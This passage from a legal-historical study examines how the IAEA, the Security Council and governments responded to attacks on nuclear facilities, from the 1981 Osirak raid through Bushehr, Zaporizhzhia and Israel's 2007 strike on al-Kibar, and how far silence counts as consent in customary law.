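In resolution 381, adopted on 26 September 1981, the IAEA's General Conference called the raid "an attack against the Agency and its safeguards regime" and immediately stopped assistance to Israel. It would consider suspending Israel in 1982 if Israel had not by then complied with Security Council Resolution 487, which called on it to accept safeguards on its nuclear facilities. The vote was 51 to 8, with 27 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1982).

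Among the states that opposed the text or abstained, only Israel defended the raid. Britain condemned the raid again on behalf of the European Community. Sweden, which also abstained, said that building a research reactor "could certainly not be viewed as a threatened or imminent armed attack". These governments objected to the threat of suspension. Article XIX.B of the IAEA Statute allows suspension only for persistent violators, and the Statute does not require members to put all their facilities under safeguards.

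The United States added that a single raid could not be a persistent violation and that the raid had breached no specific article of the Statute. It also denied that the raid had damaged the safeguards regime, although three months earlier it had voted for Resolution 487, which called the raid a serious threat to that regime. Syria replied that the Israeli Prime Minister's threat to destroy other Arab reactors made the violation persistent. India rejected the emphasis on safeguards and said the attack would have been "equally reprehensible" if Iraq had accepted no inspections and stayed out of the NPT.

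Israel did not comply, and the Conference voted on suspension on the morning of 24 September 1982. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983) gives the result as 43 in favour, 27 against and 16 abstentions, four votes short of the two-thirds required. Many opponents cited "universality", the principle that UN bodies should keep all states as members. Iraq's delegate answered that the Statute does not mention universality, and that a rule against ever suspending a member would make Article XIX.B pointless.

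That afternoon Iraq moved to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, the papers by which a government names its delegates. The motion needed only a simple majority. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983), the delegates split 40 to 40, and the president announced the motion had failed. Madagascar's delegate then said he had been present and wanted to vote yes. The president counted his vote on the legal director's advice, and the motion passed 41 to 40.

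The British, American and Italian delegations walked out. Denmark's delegate complained that the Conference had in effect suspended a member by simple majority, when the Statute required two-thirds. His objection had some merit, but the session closed that evening and Israel lost very little in practice.

The United States had warned before the vote that it would reconsider its place in the agency. It then suspended its participation and stopped all its payments to the IAEA budget, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency*. Critics said the walkout had weakened the agency and the American commitment to non-proliferation, and by February 1983 the United States was looking for a way to resume participation.

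American delegates were back at the General Conference that October, when Iran again tried to have Israel's credentials rejected. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1984) shows that the Nordic countries blocked the attempt with a procedural motion that passed by 52 votes to 24, with 7 abstentions.

The same day, the Conference adopted resolution 409 by 49 votes to 24, with 17 abstentions. In it, the Conference threatened to withhold research contracts from Israel, stop buying Israeli equipment and hold no meetings there unless Israel withdrew its threat to attack again. In 1985 Iraq and its co-sponsors asked the Conference to impose these measures. The legal director advised that they, too, amounted to suspending rights of membership and so needed a two-thirds majority. The draft resolution failed with 41 votes in favour, 30 against and 19 abstentions,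 according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eightieth Plenary Meeting* (1986).

These votes show how hard it is to punish an attack through the IAEA, which depends on its members' money and cooperation. In 1982 the United States, a large contributor, was prepared to withdraw both. The votes are a poor guide to what Western governments thought of Israel's self-defence argument, because most of them condemned the raid and opposed the penalty in the same speech.

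### Four versions of the rule

Members also wanted a general rule, because Article 56 of Additional Protocol I does not cover research reactors like Osirak. The IAEA's *Prohibition of All Armed Attacks Against Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes* (1991) reprints four General Conference resolutions on the subject, and their wording differs in important ways.

In resolution 407 of October 1983, the Conference declared that all armed attacks on nuclear installations devoted to peaceful purposes "should be explicitly prohibited" and urged members to work for binding international rules. By a show of hands, 69 states voted in favour and 2 against, with 16 abstentions. Britain said it voted against partly because it thought the text misdescribed Additional Protocol I. The United States said it could not support the text because the IAEA was the wrong forum.

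Resolution 444 of September 1985 is the strongest of the four. It states the Conference's view that any armed attack on such facilities, or threat of one, violates the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA Statute. The reference to the Statute contradicted what the United States had argued in 1981. The Conference adopted the resolution without a vote, although the United States objected that it prejudged disarmament talks in Geneva.

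Two years later, in resolution 475, the Conference was more cautious. It recalled by number the paragraphs of resolution 444 that urged new rules and offered technical help, but not the paragraph on illegality. It said it was convinced of the need to prohibit attacks on installations from which radioactive releases "with grave consequences" could occur. This test depends on the harm an attack would do, regardless of the site's purpose. It would protect a working reactor, but probably not an unfuelled one. A treaty based on this test might well have permitted the Osirak raid, which had started the campaign for a ban.

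Resolution 533 of September 1990 again covers unfinished reactors. The Conference recognised that an attack on a safeguarded facility, "in operation or under construction", would create a situation in which the Security Council "would have to act immediately". It also encouraged members to be ready to give peaceful assistance to the state attacked. But the Conference cannot instruct the Council to act or override a veto.

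### Why ban what is already unlawful?

In resolution 444 the Conference called attacks a violation of international law and, in the next paragraph, urged members to adopt binding rules against them. A government that has bombed a reactor could argue that the call for new rules shows such attacks were not already banned.

The two paragraphs are easier to reconcile if we separate the law on the use of force from humanitarian law. The Charter already forbids one state from bombing another's reactor, but when a state acts in lawful self-defence, only humanitarian law protects the reactor. For example, a country under invasion might want to bomb an enrichment plant that makes fuel for the invader's submarines. Today that attack may be lawful if the plant is a military objective and the country takes proper care to protect civilians. A treaty banning all attacks on nuclear sites would prohibit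 it.

The more plausible reading of the declaration in resolution 444 is that a peaceful facility can never by itself give another state grounds for self-defence. The literal reading goes too far, because "any" armed attack would include one made in lawful self-defence, and the General Conference has no power to amend Article 51. The United States opposed the resolution but accepted the general rule. Its delegate said that his country regarded the use of force against states, including attacks on nuclear facilities, as a violation of the Charter.

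The resolutions are not binding. *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (Mayhew 2025), a survey for a research centre in Vienna, describes them as expressions of members' political will. They can still be evidence of *opinio juris*, and governments have cited them again since 2025. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that the evidential value of a General Assembly resolution depends on its content and the conditions of its adoption, and that many negative votes and abstentions reduce that value.

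By the same approach, none of the IAEA texts is ideal evidence. Resolution 407 has a large recorded majority, but "should be prohibited" describes a law its supporters wanted rather than one they thought already existed. Resolution 444 describes existing law, but it was adopted without a vote and a major military power objected. Resolution 444 is decent evidence that states regard an attack on a peaceful reactor as a breach of the Charter, which most of them had already said in 1981. It is much weaker evidence of a separate customary rule that protects nuclear sites even from a state acting in self-defence.

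### Israel's promise and the word "peaceful"

In 1984 the Conference asked the Director General to personally ask the Israeli government for an undertaking not to attack peaceful nuclear facilities again. He reported in September 1985 that his efforts had been inconclusive, but Israel sent him a letter that same week. On 26 September its delegate told the Conference on his government's behalf that Israel would not attack or threaten "any nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes" in the Middle East, including Iraq, or elsewhere.

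The Conference responded with resolution 443 (text in the IAEA's *Consequences of the Israeli Military Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Reactor*), noting that Israel "has thereby committed itself" not to attack such facilities. The vote was 30 to 21, with 36 abstentions. Israel did not vote in favour, because the text singled it out for refusing safeguards, but its delegate accepted the substance of the paragraphs recording its promise.

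Jamaica called Israel's promise binding. That position is defensible because in 1974 the ICJ held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But Israel described the promise as following from its "stated policy", and governments change their policies. Syria's delegate said that Israel's stated policy had already led it to bomb one reactor.

The larger difficulty is that Israel had never accepted that Osirak was peaceful, so the promise might not have prevented the raid that prompted it. Its effect depends on who decides whether a facility is peaceful. Every government calls its own programme peaceful, so the promise would cover every facility if the owner decided, and it would prohibit no attacks if the attacker did.

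The alternative is to let the IAEA decide through its safeguards whether a facility is peaceful, and Israel seemed to come close to accepting this. It told the Conference that safeguards bring "evidence" of a facility's peaceful operation. The European Community took this to mean that safeguards settled the question. Syria's delegate noticed that Israel had not said "*the* evidence", and compared the omission with the dispute over whether Security Council Resolution 242 required Israel to leave "the" occupied territories or only some of them. Iraq's delegate quoted an Israeli ambassador as telling the press that the IAEA's opinion would be "a very strong indication". Asked whether Israel would therefore spare any site that inspectors judged non-military, the ambassador had, by the delegate's account, said he would not contradict the questioner.

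Other governments disagreed about the safeguards test too. In the 1983 debate, Belgium wanted the test written into the rule and abstained on resolution 407 because it was missing. France feared that such a test would make a "pre-emptive attack" on a facility look legitimate merely because its owner had refused inspections. Iran pointed out in 1985 that, by this logic, Israel's own uninspected facilities must be military.

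The safeguards test still seems the most workable, because neither the owner nor the attacker decides whether a facility qualifies, and because the Conference used it for the Security Council paragraph of resolution 533. Its weakness, which Israel identified in 1981, is that inspectors see only what a state declares. The test would not protect a secret reactor such as the one at al-Kibar, even if its owner had only peaceful plans.

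### The stalled talks in Geneva

Governments that thought the IAEA was the wrong forum pointed to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, known until 1984 as the Committee on Disarmament. It works by consensus, so one member can block a treaty. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted to it a joint draft treaty on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. According to Mayhew, members debated for several years whether to add a ban on attacks on nuclear facilities, and whether the ban should cover all facilities or only peaceful ones.

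The IAEA's 1991 report describes how negotiators in Geneva sought a ban on attacks that would avoid mass destruction without creating "undue military advantages". Banning attacks on all nuclear sites would have protected bomb factories and reactors that supplied power to an army. If the ban covered only peaceful sites, negotiators again faced the question of who decides which sites are peaceful. Iraq would not have been satisfied with a ban limited to sites that could release dangerous radiation, because its destroyed reactor had held no fuel.

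Some governments also doubted that they needed new rules. Japan had proposed a comprehensive ban on attacks on peaceful installations in 1982, but the United States told the IAEA in 1985 that it was still considering whether further measures were "feasible, necessary or desirable". Britain wanted any protection to follow the terms of Article 56. In *Resolution 40/6*, the UN General Assembly asked the negotiators for an "immediate conclusion", but they never produced a treaty. The IAEA offered them technical help in February 1988 and received an acknowledgement five months later, but had heard nothing more by August 1991.

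### Later declarations and the bans that bind

The General Conference returned to the subject in 2009, which Mayhew attributes to Israel's destruction of al-Kibar two years earlier. This time it adopted only a decision, which added no new rule but recalled resolutions 444 and 533 and noted that members had thoroughly discussed all aspects of the issue.

The parties to the NPT, who meet about every five years to review the treaty, have also been cautious. Canada's delegate told the IAEA in 1985 that that year's review conference had recorded unanimous concern about attacks on safeguarded facilities, while acknowledging that the matter was before the negotiators in Geneva. In 2010 the parties called by consensus for adherence to the IAEA's 2009 decision. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document.

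Two treaties contain a binding ban written specifically for nuclear installations. One is the agreement India and Pakistan signed on 31 December 1988. Each promised not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other country. Every year they tell each other the coordinates of their nuclear facilities, including military ones, which avoids the argument over what counts as peaceful. The agreement has no verification, so neither side has to let in inspectors, but a facility missing from the list may stay secret.

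The Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, has a similar provision. In Article 11, each party promises not to take, assist or encourage any action aimed at an armed attack "by conventional or other means" on nuclear installations in the zone. The article does not mention peaceful purposes either, but doing so would add little because the parties have given up nuclear weapons. No other nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty has such a clause.

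Both bans protect every installation within a defined area, but they apply only to the states that joined them. Neither applied to Israel when it bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran, or to the United States when it bombed Iran.

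## Nuclear sites attacked during wars already under way

Iran, Iraq and the American-led coalition of 1991 attacked nuclear sites during larger wars, and governments said far less about those attacks than about Israel's strike on Osirak. The main rule of humanitarian law on such attacks, Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, covers few of the sites that states have bombed.

### What Article 56 protects

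Article 56 protects "works and installations containing dangerous forces", a category limited to dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations. Most civilian objects lose their protection if they become military objectives. A nuclear power station generally keeps its protection even then, if an attack may release radiation and so cause severe losses among civilians. The same rule covers other military objectives close by, such as a gun battery beside the reactor hall. The article also prohibits reprisals, so a state may not bomb an enemy's power station in retaliation for the bombing of its own.

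*Dangerous forces* (Zeith and Giorgou, 2022), by two legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes this rule from ordinary proportionality. Proportionality compares the expected harm to civilians with the expected military gain, so a large gain can justify considerable harm. Article 56 disregards military gain and considers only whether the attack may release radiation and cause severe losses, including cancers that appear years later. Because the possibility is enough, Zeith and Giorgou argue that the attacker must establish that its attack cannot have these effects.

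The protection ends only if the station supplies power in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. Zeith and Giorgou read both conditions strictly. In their view, supplying an arms factory or a national grid that the army also uses is not direct support, and an attack is often not the only feasible way because the attacker can cut the power lines instead. Even where the exception applies, they doubt that an attack releasing windborne radiation could pass the ordinary proportionality test.

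Article 56 does not cover research reactors or enrichment plants, and it gives little protection to an unfinished power station, which has no radiation to release. Such sites still have the general protection given to civilian objects, and the Protocol requires attackers to presume civilian use in case of doubt. But if an enrichment plant serves a weapons programme, it may be a military objective, and then only the general duties of proportionality and precaution protect the people living near it.

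Several of the states most likely to fight over nuclear sites are also not parties to the Protocol. Mayhew lists Russia, Ukraine and Syria as parties, but Iran, Israel and the United States have never joined, and Iraq joined only in 2010. Article 56 therefore did not bind any of these four during the attacks of 1980 to 1991.

Only customary law binds them. *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), part of the ICRC's study of custom, finds that a state attacking such an installation must take "particular care" to avoid releasing dangerous forces. This is much weaker than Article 56. Under customary law alone, a commander may attack a power station that has become a military objective, provided he fully weighs the radiation risk against the military gain.

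### Tuwaitha and Bushehr in the Iran–Iraq war

On 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran, four Iranian Phantom jets crossed the border and climbed until Iraqi radar could detect them. Two then dropped below the radar and flew on to Tuwaitha, according to Unredacted's *When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012). The raid did no lasting damage to Osirak. Later accounts, including Mayhew's, attribute it to Iran rather than Israel.

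Iran could easily justify using force against Iraq's Osirak reactor as self-defence against an actual armed attack, because Iraq had invaded. The raid seems harder to justify under humanitarian law. The unfuelled research reactor was contributing nothing to the invasion, so Iran would have had to argue that a possible future bomb made it a military objective. Iran had little need to defend the raid, however, because the Security Council adopted no resolution on it. The Council did condemn Israel for bombing the same reactor eight months later.

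Iraq's attacks on Bushehr are better evidence of what governments thought, because Iran complained about them for years. Bushehr was to be a two-reactor, 2,400-megawatt power station, but its German builder had stopped work in 1979. Iran counted seven Iraqi attacks on the site between March 1984 and November 1987. The first missile hit the perimeter and damaged a workshop. The worst day was 17 November 1987, when Iraq attacked twice. Reza Amrollahi, who headed Iran's atomic energy organisation and wrote most of its complaints, reported that the first raid that day killed nine staff and one foreign expert (Amrollahi, 1987, *Telex Messages to the Director General*).

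After the first attack he asked the IAEA for an extraordinary session of the Board. Hans Blix, the Director General, replied about a month later. In his letter, reproduced in the IAEA's *Correspondence Between the President of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran* (1984), Blix called an attack on a peaceful installation "a very serious matter" and quoted Article 56. He added that the plant was unfinished and held no fissionable material that could be dangerous if released. He found insufficient grounds for a special session, but said Iran could ask for a place on the agenda in June.

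Iran did ask the Board to consider the matter, but when the Board met on 5 June, Iraq proposed leaving the item off the agenda, with Egypt's support. Amrollahi, speaking for Iran as an observer, said Iran was entitled to the treatment Iraq had received in similar circumstances. He recalled that Iran had condemned Israel's attack on Iraq even while fighting Iraq, but did not mention Iran's raid on Tuwaitha. Iraq's delegate interrupted to say that the war should be discussed "elsewhere". No other governor spoke, and the Board adopted its agenda without the item, according to the record in the IAEA's *Request by the Resident Representative of Iraq* (1984).

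Amrollahi had a point about similar circumstances, since Osirak had also been unfinished and unfuelled, and the Board had condemned that raid within five days. Rajaie-Khorassani (1985) circulated a letter from Amrollahi at the UN in *Letter dated 26 April 1985 from the Permanent Representative*. Amrollahi asked whether Iraq was free to destroy the plant because it was only 85 per cent complete, and why the IAEA had sent nobody to look at the damage. He also demanded Iraq's expulsion from the agency.

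The one real difference between the Osirak and Bushehr cases was that inspectors were checking the French uranium at Tuwaitha when Israel attacked, while Bushehr was not yet under safeguards. The Security Council had condemned the Osirak raid partly as a threat to the safeguards system, reasoning that did not apply to Bushehr in 1984. But resolution 407, on which Iran relied, does not mention safeguards. In resolution 444 of 1985, which Iran says it initiated, the General Conference also declared that the IAEA would examine any armed attack on a peaceful installation.

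Iran then tried to remove the difference by telling the Board in February 1987 that it had moved nuclear material to Bushehr and had notified the agency. In the IAEA's *Request by the Resident Representative of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (1987), it also alleged that Iraq had attacked the research reactor in Tehran, which was running and under routine inspection. If this is true, the absence of safeguards cannot fully explain the muted response to Iran's complaints.

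The new material at Bushehr made little difference to the IAEA's response. After the November raids, Blix sent condolences and offered to send a mission if Iran first described the state of the material. He said the amount on site was too small to create a significant hazard to the public. He did not condemn the raids in his letter, which appears in the IAEA's *Telex Messages to the Director General* (1987). He had spoken more strongly in general terms in 1985, when he told the Board that the Middle East needed firm assurance that peaceful reactors "would be immune from attack". Amrollahi reminded him of this statement in *Cable Addressed to the Director General by Mr. R. Amrollahi* (1987).

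Iraq never claimed a right to bomb the plant. In 1984 it called Iran's complaint a "clear fabrication". In the IAEA's *Statement Made by the Governor from Iraq in the Board of Governors* (1987), Iraq said it was still committed to sparing peaceful nuclear facilities and had not attacked the site, although the nearby port lay in a declared war zone. It also said that the IAEA had no direct responsibility for a site without nuclear material or safeguards, and that the proper remedy was to end the war. Iran, however, cited an Iraqi military communiqué as confirmation of the raids of November 1987.

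If Iran's account of the facts is correct, the attacks were probably unlawful even if Article 56 is set aside. The half-built power station had no fuel and contributed nothing to Iran's war effort, so it was a civilian object that Iraq could not lawfully target. If Iraq was aiming at the port, it still had to take precautions to avoid hitting the plant. By emphasizing radiation, the IAEA made the complaint look weaker than it was.

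### Tuwaitha, Dimona and Krško in 1991

The coalition that bombed Tuwaitha in January 1991 had the Security Council's permission to use force, which Israel had lacked ten years earlier. In resolution 678 of November 1990, the Council authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq did not withdraw by 15 January. The mandate did not mention nuclear sites, but it included restoring peace and security in the area, which a coalition lawyer could read as covering Iraq's weapons programmes as well as its troops in Kuwait.

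The mandate settled whether the coalition could fight Iraq, but not whether Tuwaitha was a military objective or whether the attackers took enough care. The IAEA had promised in resolution 444 to examine such an attack. Blix raised the bombing with the Board in February 1991, but according to the IAEA's report that August, the Board did not discuss it then and had not since considered it under the General Conference's resolution on armed attacks. The Conference had adopted its latest resolution on such attacks four months before the bombing.

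Iraq meanwhile fired about 42 missiles at Israel, which had not joined the coalition. Most were aimed at Tel Aviv and Haifa, but in February Iraq also fired several towards Dimona, the site of Israel's uninspected reactor, and missed. If the two countries were still at war, as Yoram Dinstein's theory holds, Iraq needed no new justification. The usual view is that Iraq had no right to attack Israel, because Israel had not attacked it.

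Dimona itself is a harder case under humanitarian law. If the reactor was making plutonium for bombs, as many governments believed, it was arguably a military objective. Article 56 would not have covered it, because it was not a power station. But the reactor was working, and Iraq's missiles were too inaccurate to hit a chosen building reliably, so firing them toward it hardly amounted to "particular care". The IAEA's August report, which describes the danger to nuclear sites that year, does not mention Dimona.

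It does mention Krško, a working power station in Slovenia, where fighting broke out in June 1991 after the republic declared independence from Yugoslavia. On 4 July the acting Director General asked the Yugoslav president to confirm that no military action would endanger the plant. The Yugoslav government replied within four days that the plant's safety was a "continuing and undiminished concern", and the agency received no evidence of damage. Yugoslavia had joined Additional Protocol II, which governs civil wars. Its Article 15 protects nuclear power stations without the military-support exception in Article 56 of Additional Protocol I.

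The agency could act faster over Krško than over Bushehr because it was asking for a precaution. It did not have to decide who had attacked whom, and no government had to defend a raid it had already carried out.

### Zaporizhzhia and the seven pillars

Russia has occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, since 4 March 2022. Unlike the belligerents of the 1980s, Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Protocol I. Article 56 restricts attacks on the plant by either side. Under the same article, the side that holds the plant should avoid placing military objectives nearby, apart from what it needs for defence. Zeith and Giorgou add that the controlling side must maintain the backup generators and let staff work without coercion.

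Fighting has nonetheless continued around the plant. Shelling has threatened its external power and cooling water supplies, and in April 2024 drones struck the containment structure of one reactor. Mayhew reported in February 2025 that all the reactors were shut down and that the strikes had released no radioactivity. Even shut-down reactors need electricity for cooling, so an attack on a distant substation can endanger the plant.

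Rafael Grossi, Blix's successor but two, introduced "seven indispensable pillars" in March 2022 to deal with such dangers. They call for:

- physically intact facilities;
- working safety and security systems;
- staff who can make decisions free of undue pressure;
- secure power from outside the site;
- uninterrupted supplies and transport;
- radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements;
- reliable communication with the regulator.

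The pillars draw on existing IAEA guidance and do not bind states, but in some respects they are stricter than the law. In the IAEA's *Update 305* (2025), Grossi said that shelling or drone attacks near nuclear power plants "must not occur", whatever their intended targets, because they put staff under stress. Article 56 bans a strike on a nearby military objective only if it may cause a dangerous release. The pillars also let Grossi describe a danger without naming the attacker or ruling on the war. Global Issues' *UN nuclear agency chief ‘deeply concerned’ by reports of latest attack* (2026) recounts how the agency returned to its safety principles that year after strikes near Bushehr, by then a working plant.

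The IAEA's members have been less neutral. In September 2025, 62 states voted in the General Conference for a resolution calling on Russia to leave the plant immediately and return it to Ukrainian control, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *IAEA General Conference adopted a resolution demanding the immediate de-occupation* (2025). Those states make up about a third of the membership.

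The Board's seventh resolution on the war, in March 2026, was milder. According to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *International Atomic Energy Agency Board of Governors Adopts Resolution on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the Board said that attacks on the infrastructure supplying outside power to nuclear plants directly threaten nuclear safety, and it supported further expert missions. Twenty states voted for the resolution, ten abstained, and Russia, China, Niger and the United States voted against.

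The United States had never before opposed one of these resolutions. It said it still supported the IAEA's work in Ukraine but considered the text "unnecessary" and unhelpful to peace, according to a Reuters report relayed by Bulin in *The US, Russia vote against IAEA resolution condemning attacks*. Nothing in that explanation suggests that Washington thought the attacks lawful. Its vote on nuclear safety changed along with its approach to ending the war.

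### How a wider war changes the question

When a state raids a nuclear site in peacetime, governments have to say whether it had the right to use force at all. During a war, they have usually already answered that question for the whole conflict or decided to avoid it, and they tend to treat an attack on a nuclear site the same way. The Security Council had authorised the 1991 Gulf War, so its members had little reason to reopen the question over the attack on Tuwaitha. Many governments had condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the demand that Russia give up the Zaporizhzhia plant followed from that.

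During the Iran-Iraq war, most governments cared more about getting a ceasefire than about assigning blame. In resolution 598 of July 1987, the Security Council deplored the bombing of cities, attacks on neutral shipping and the use of chemical weapons, but did not mention Bushehr. This reluctance to assign blame did not help Israel when it bombed Osirak in 1981, because Israel had no part in Iraq's war with Iran and its raid opened a separate dispute.

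A state defending itself must keep its force necessary and proportionate throughout a war, and in the *Oil Platforms* case the ICJ examined particular American attacks made during the Iran–Iraq war. Humanitarian law also applies to every strike, but a complaint under it depends on what the target was used for and what the attacker knew, which outsiders often cannot establish during the fighting. The IAEA can describe the damage, but it has no authority to decide whether a target was a military objective.

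Silence about these attacks is therefore poor evidence that they were lawful. Iraq denied attacking Bushehr, so it claimed no legal right that other states could accept or reject. The Council was also slow to blame Iraq for using chemical weapons, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade, and nobody concludes that their use had become legal. The silence in 1991 is, however, evidence against the widest reading of resolution 444, under which any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility is illegal whatever the circumstances. If the Board's members had believed in a ban that strict, they would have had to ask whether the sites bombed in Iraq were peaceful, but they didn't ask this.

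Governments also have a reason to describe a new raid as part of an old war, as Dinstein did in defending the Osirak raid. Israel had stronger grounds for claiming a continuing war with Iran in 2025, because the two countries had exchanged missile fire the year before.

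## The 2007 strike on al-Kibar and the meaning of silence

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. American intelligence officials later said it was an almost finished nuclear reactor. Israel had defended the Osirak raid at length in 1981, but it gave no legal justification for this one. Very few governments objected, and neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly acted. Some commentators have since read the silence as a sign that states are coming to accept preventive force against secret nuclear programmes. But international law treats silence as consent only under certain conditions, and the al-Kibar case does not meet them well.

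### What the governments involved disclosed

Neither Israel nor Syria wanted to discuss the raid. *Israeli Airstrike in Syria* (Weitz, 2007), a survey of the first eight weeks, reports that Israel's military censor let local journalists repeat only what foreign media had already published. President George W. Bush later recalled that the Israeli Prime Minister, Ehud Olmert, had wanted to avoid forcing Syria to retaliate. The Forward's *Israeli Silence on Syria Is Strategic* adds that an admission could only cause Israel diplomatic trouble, because other countries complained that unprovoked strikes breach international law.

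*Armed Attack on (Military) Nuclear Programs* (Karimi, 2026) cites letters of 9 September in which Syria complained to the Secretary-General and the Security Council of an act of aggression. In public, Syria complained only that Israeli aircraft had violated its airspace and dropped some explosives in a remote area. Its officials first said that air defences had chased the aircraft away, and later that the bombs had fallen on open desert or on an empty warehouse. The Vice-President said the target was an Arab League agricultural centre, but the centre denied it.

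On 1 October President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit a building "related to the military", according to the Arms Control Association's *Clues Emerge Surrounding Airstrike in Syria*. Two days later the Israeli air force acknowledged attacking a military target "deep inside Syria", but the censor still forbade anyone to identify it. By then Syria was tearing down the ruins, and within weeks it had put up a new building on the site. It denied throughout that it had been building a reactor.

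The American government confirmed the strike on 11 September but said nothing official about the target for seven months. On 24 April 2008 the CIA released a 12-minute video and gave a long briefing, saying that North Korea had been helping Syria since 2001 to build a copy of the reactor that made plutonium for North Korea's own bombs. The design was no use for generating electricity or for research. But the agency had found no plant for making the reactor's fuel or for extracting plutonium from the spent fuel, so it had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme.

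Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, had given the same low rating before the strike, according to an account reproduced in Arms Control Wonk (2011). He later told others that he had framed his presentation to discourage an attack because the intelligence was weak. Even on the American account, the reactor was not yet running and Syria was some way from having a bomb. *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* (Spector and Cohen, 2008) concludes that few could argue that Israel had met the traditional test of necessity and imminence.

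### Who said what

North Korea was the only other state to condemn the raid at the time. Its foreign ministry called the intrusion a dangerous provocation that violated Syria's sovereignty. Many Western commentators inferred that North Koreans had died at the site. Weitz is more cautious about this inference because North Korea's state media had also condemned earlier Israeli flights over Syria in which nobody was killed.

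No Arab government except Syria's commented officially, and the Egyptian weekly *Al-Ahram* wrote of the "synchronized silence of the Arab world". Iran, Syria's closest ally, made no formal statement either. The speaker of its parliament told reporters only that the flight over Syria was not meant as a signal to Iran. A Russian deputy foreign minister reportedly advised Syria to do no more than send the UN a letter of protest.

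The General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security met from 8 October to 2 November 2007 without taking up the strike. In Syria's only recorded encounter with the subject at an Assembly disarmament meeting that autumn, an interpreter's mistake made its delegate appear to admit that Israel had hit a nuclear facility, and Syria quickly issued a denial.

Governments stayed quiet even after the CIA briefing gave them much more information. The next day, the Security Council met to extend the work of its committee on preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to the official summary, no speaker mentioned the reactor or the raid. When the parties to the NPT met in Geneva from 28 April to 9 May, the United States and Canada accused Syria of breaking its obligations but did not mention that Israel had bombed the site. Syria's official statement did not mention the raid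 either.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, was the most prominent critic. Nine days after the strike, his agency announced that it knew of no undeclared nuclear facility in Syria and expected any country with information to hand it over. Carnegie Endowment (2011) describes how the inspectors got no significant help from Israel or the United States, which held most of the intelligence, for the first six months. On 25 April 2008 ElBaradei deplored this delay and criticised Israel's unilateral use of force for "undermining the due process of verification".

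ElBaradei repeated both complaints to the Board of Governors in June and called the episode "deeply regrettable". He also reminded the Board that Syria had been obliged to report the planning and construction of any nuclear facility. According to the official summary, the Board did not debate the matter further. ElBaradei objected that Israel had bombed a building before inspectors could find out what it was, but he did not say whether Israel could plead self-defence.

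### The finding against Syria

Inspectors visited the site in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles and refused the inspectors a second visit. In May 2011 Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

On 9 June 2011 the IAEA Board found Syria in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The vote was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions. The Board traditionally decides by consensus, and the Carnegie Endowment discussed that week whether a divided vote would make the referral less legitimate. Russia and China voted against the referral, and either could veto any measure in the Security Council. The Council adopted no resolution on the matter.

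The finding settled an argument about when Syria had to declare the reactor. Under its safeguards agreement, as Spector and Cohen explain, Syria had to declare a new facility as soon as it decided to build one, so its breach began years before the reactor could have held any fuel. Some analysts had thought in 2007 that the NPT did not require a state to declare a reactor in the early stages of construction.

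The IAEA Board did not comment on the bombing. In 2021 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries, told the Board that it deeply regretted this omission (*Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*). It cited the Director General's November 2008 report that Israel's use of force and the late arrival of intelligence had both severely hampered the inspectors.

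That point has some bearing on the tolerance argument. If a strike is meant to enforce the non-proliferation rules, it matters that this one destroyed much of the evidence of the breach. Syria then cleared away the rest, and the Board needed almost four years to reach a finding. The vote is also poor evidence that the majority approved of the raid, because a government could think both that Syria had hidden a reactor and that Israel had no right to bomb it.

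### When silence counts as consent

A state that fails to object to another's conduct may lose a right of its own. In the *Pedra Branca* case of 2008, the ICJ awarded Singapore a small island that had once belonged to Johor, now part of Malaysia. It did so partly because Malaysia and Johor had not protested over many years while Singapore behaved as the owner. The Court observed that "silence may also speak", but only if the other state's conduct calls for a response. Lawyers call such silence acquiescence.

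The al-Kibar argument treats the silence of governments everywhere as evidence that they accept a new rule of customary law, one that any state could later invoke. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed this use of silence in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, completed in 2018. Under conclusion 10(3), a failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence of acceptance as law (*opinio juris*) if states were "in a position to react" and the circumstances "called for some reaction".

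Even when both conditions hold, silence only "may" serve as evidence, so it has to be weighed against what governments have said elsewhere. One government warned during the drafting that the rule could burden states without the means to react to every event. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), a Harvard study of silence in use-of-force law, goes further and concludes that no amount of silence has clear doctrinal force. It finds that scholars who rely on silence usually do so to support relatively broad claims of a right to use force. It also notes that many governments may never hear of a claim they are supposed to have accepted, because not every state learns promptly of the Article 51 letters sent to the Security Council.

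### What states knew, and when

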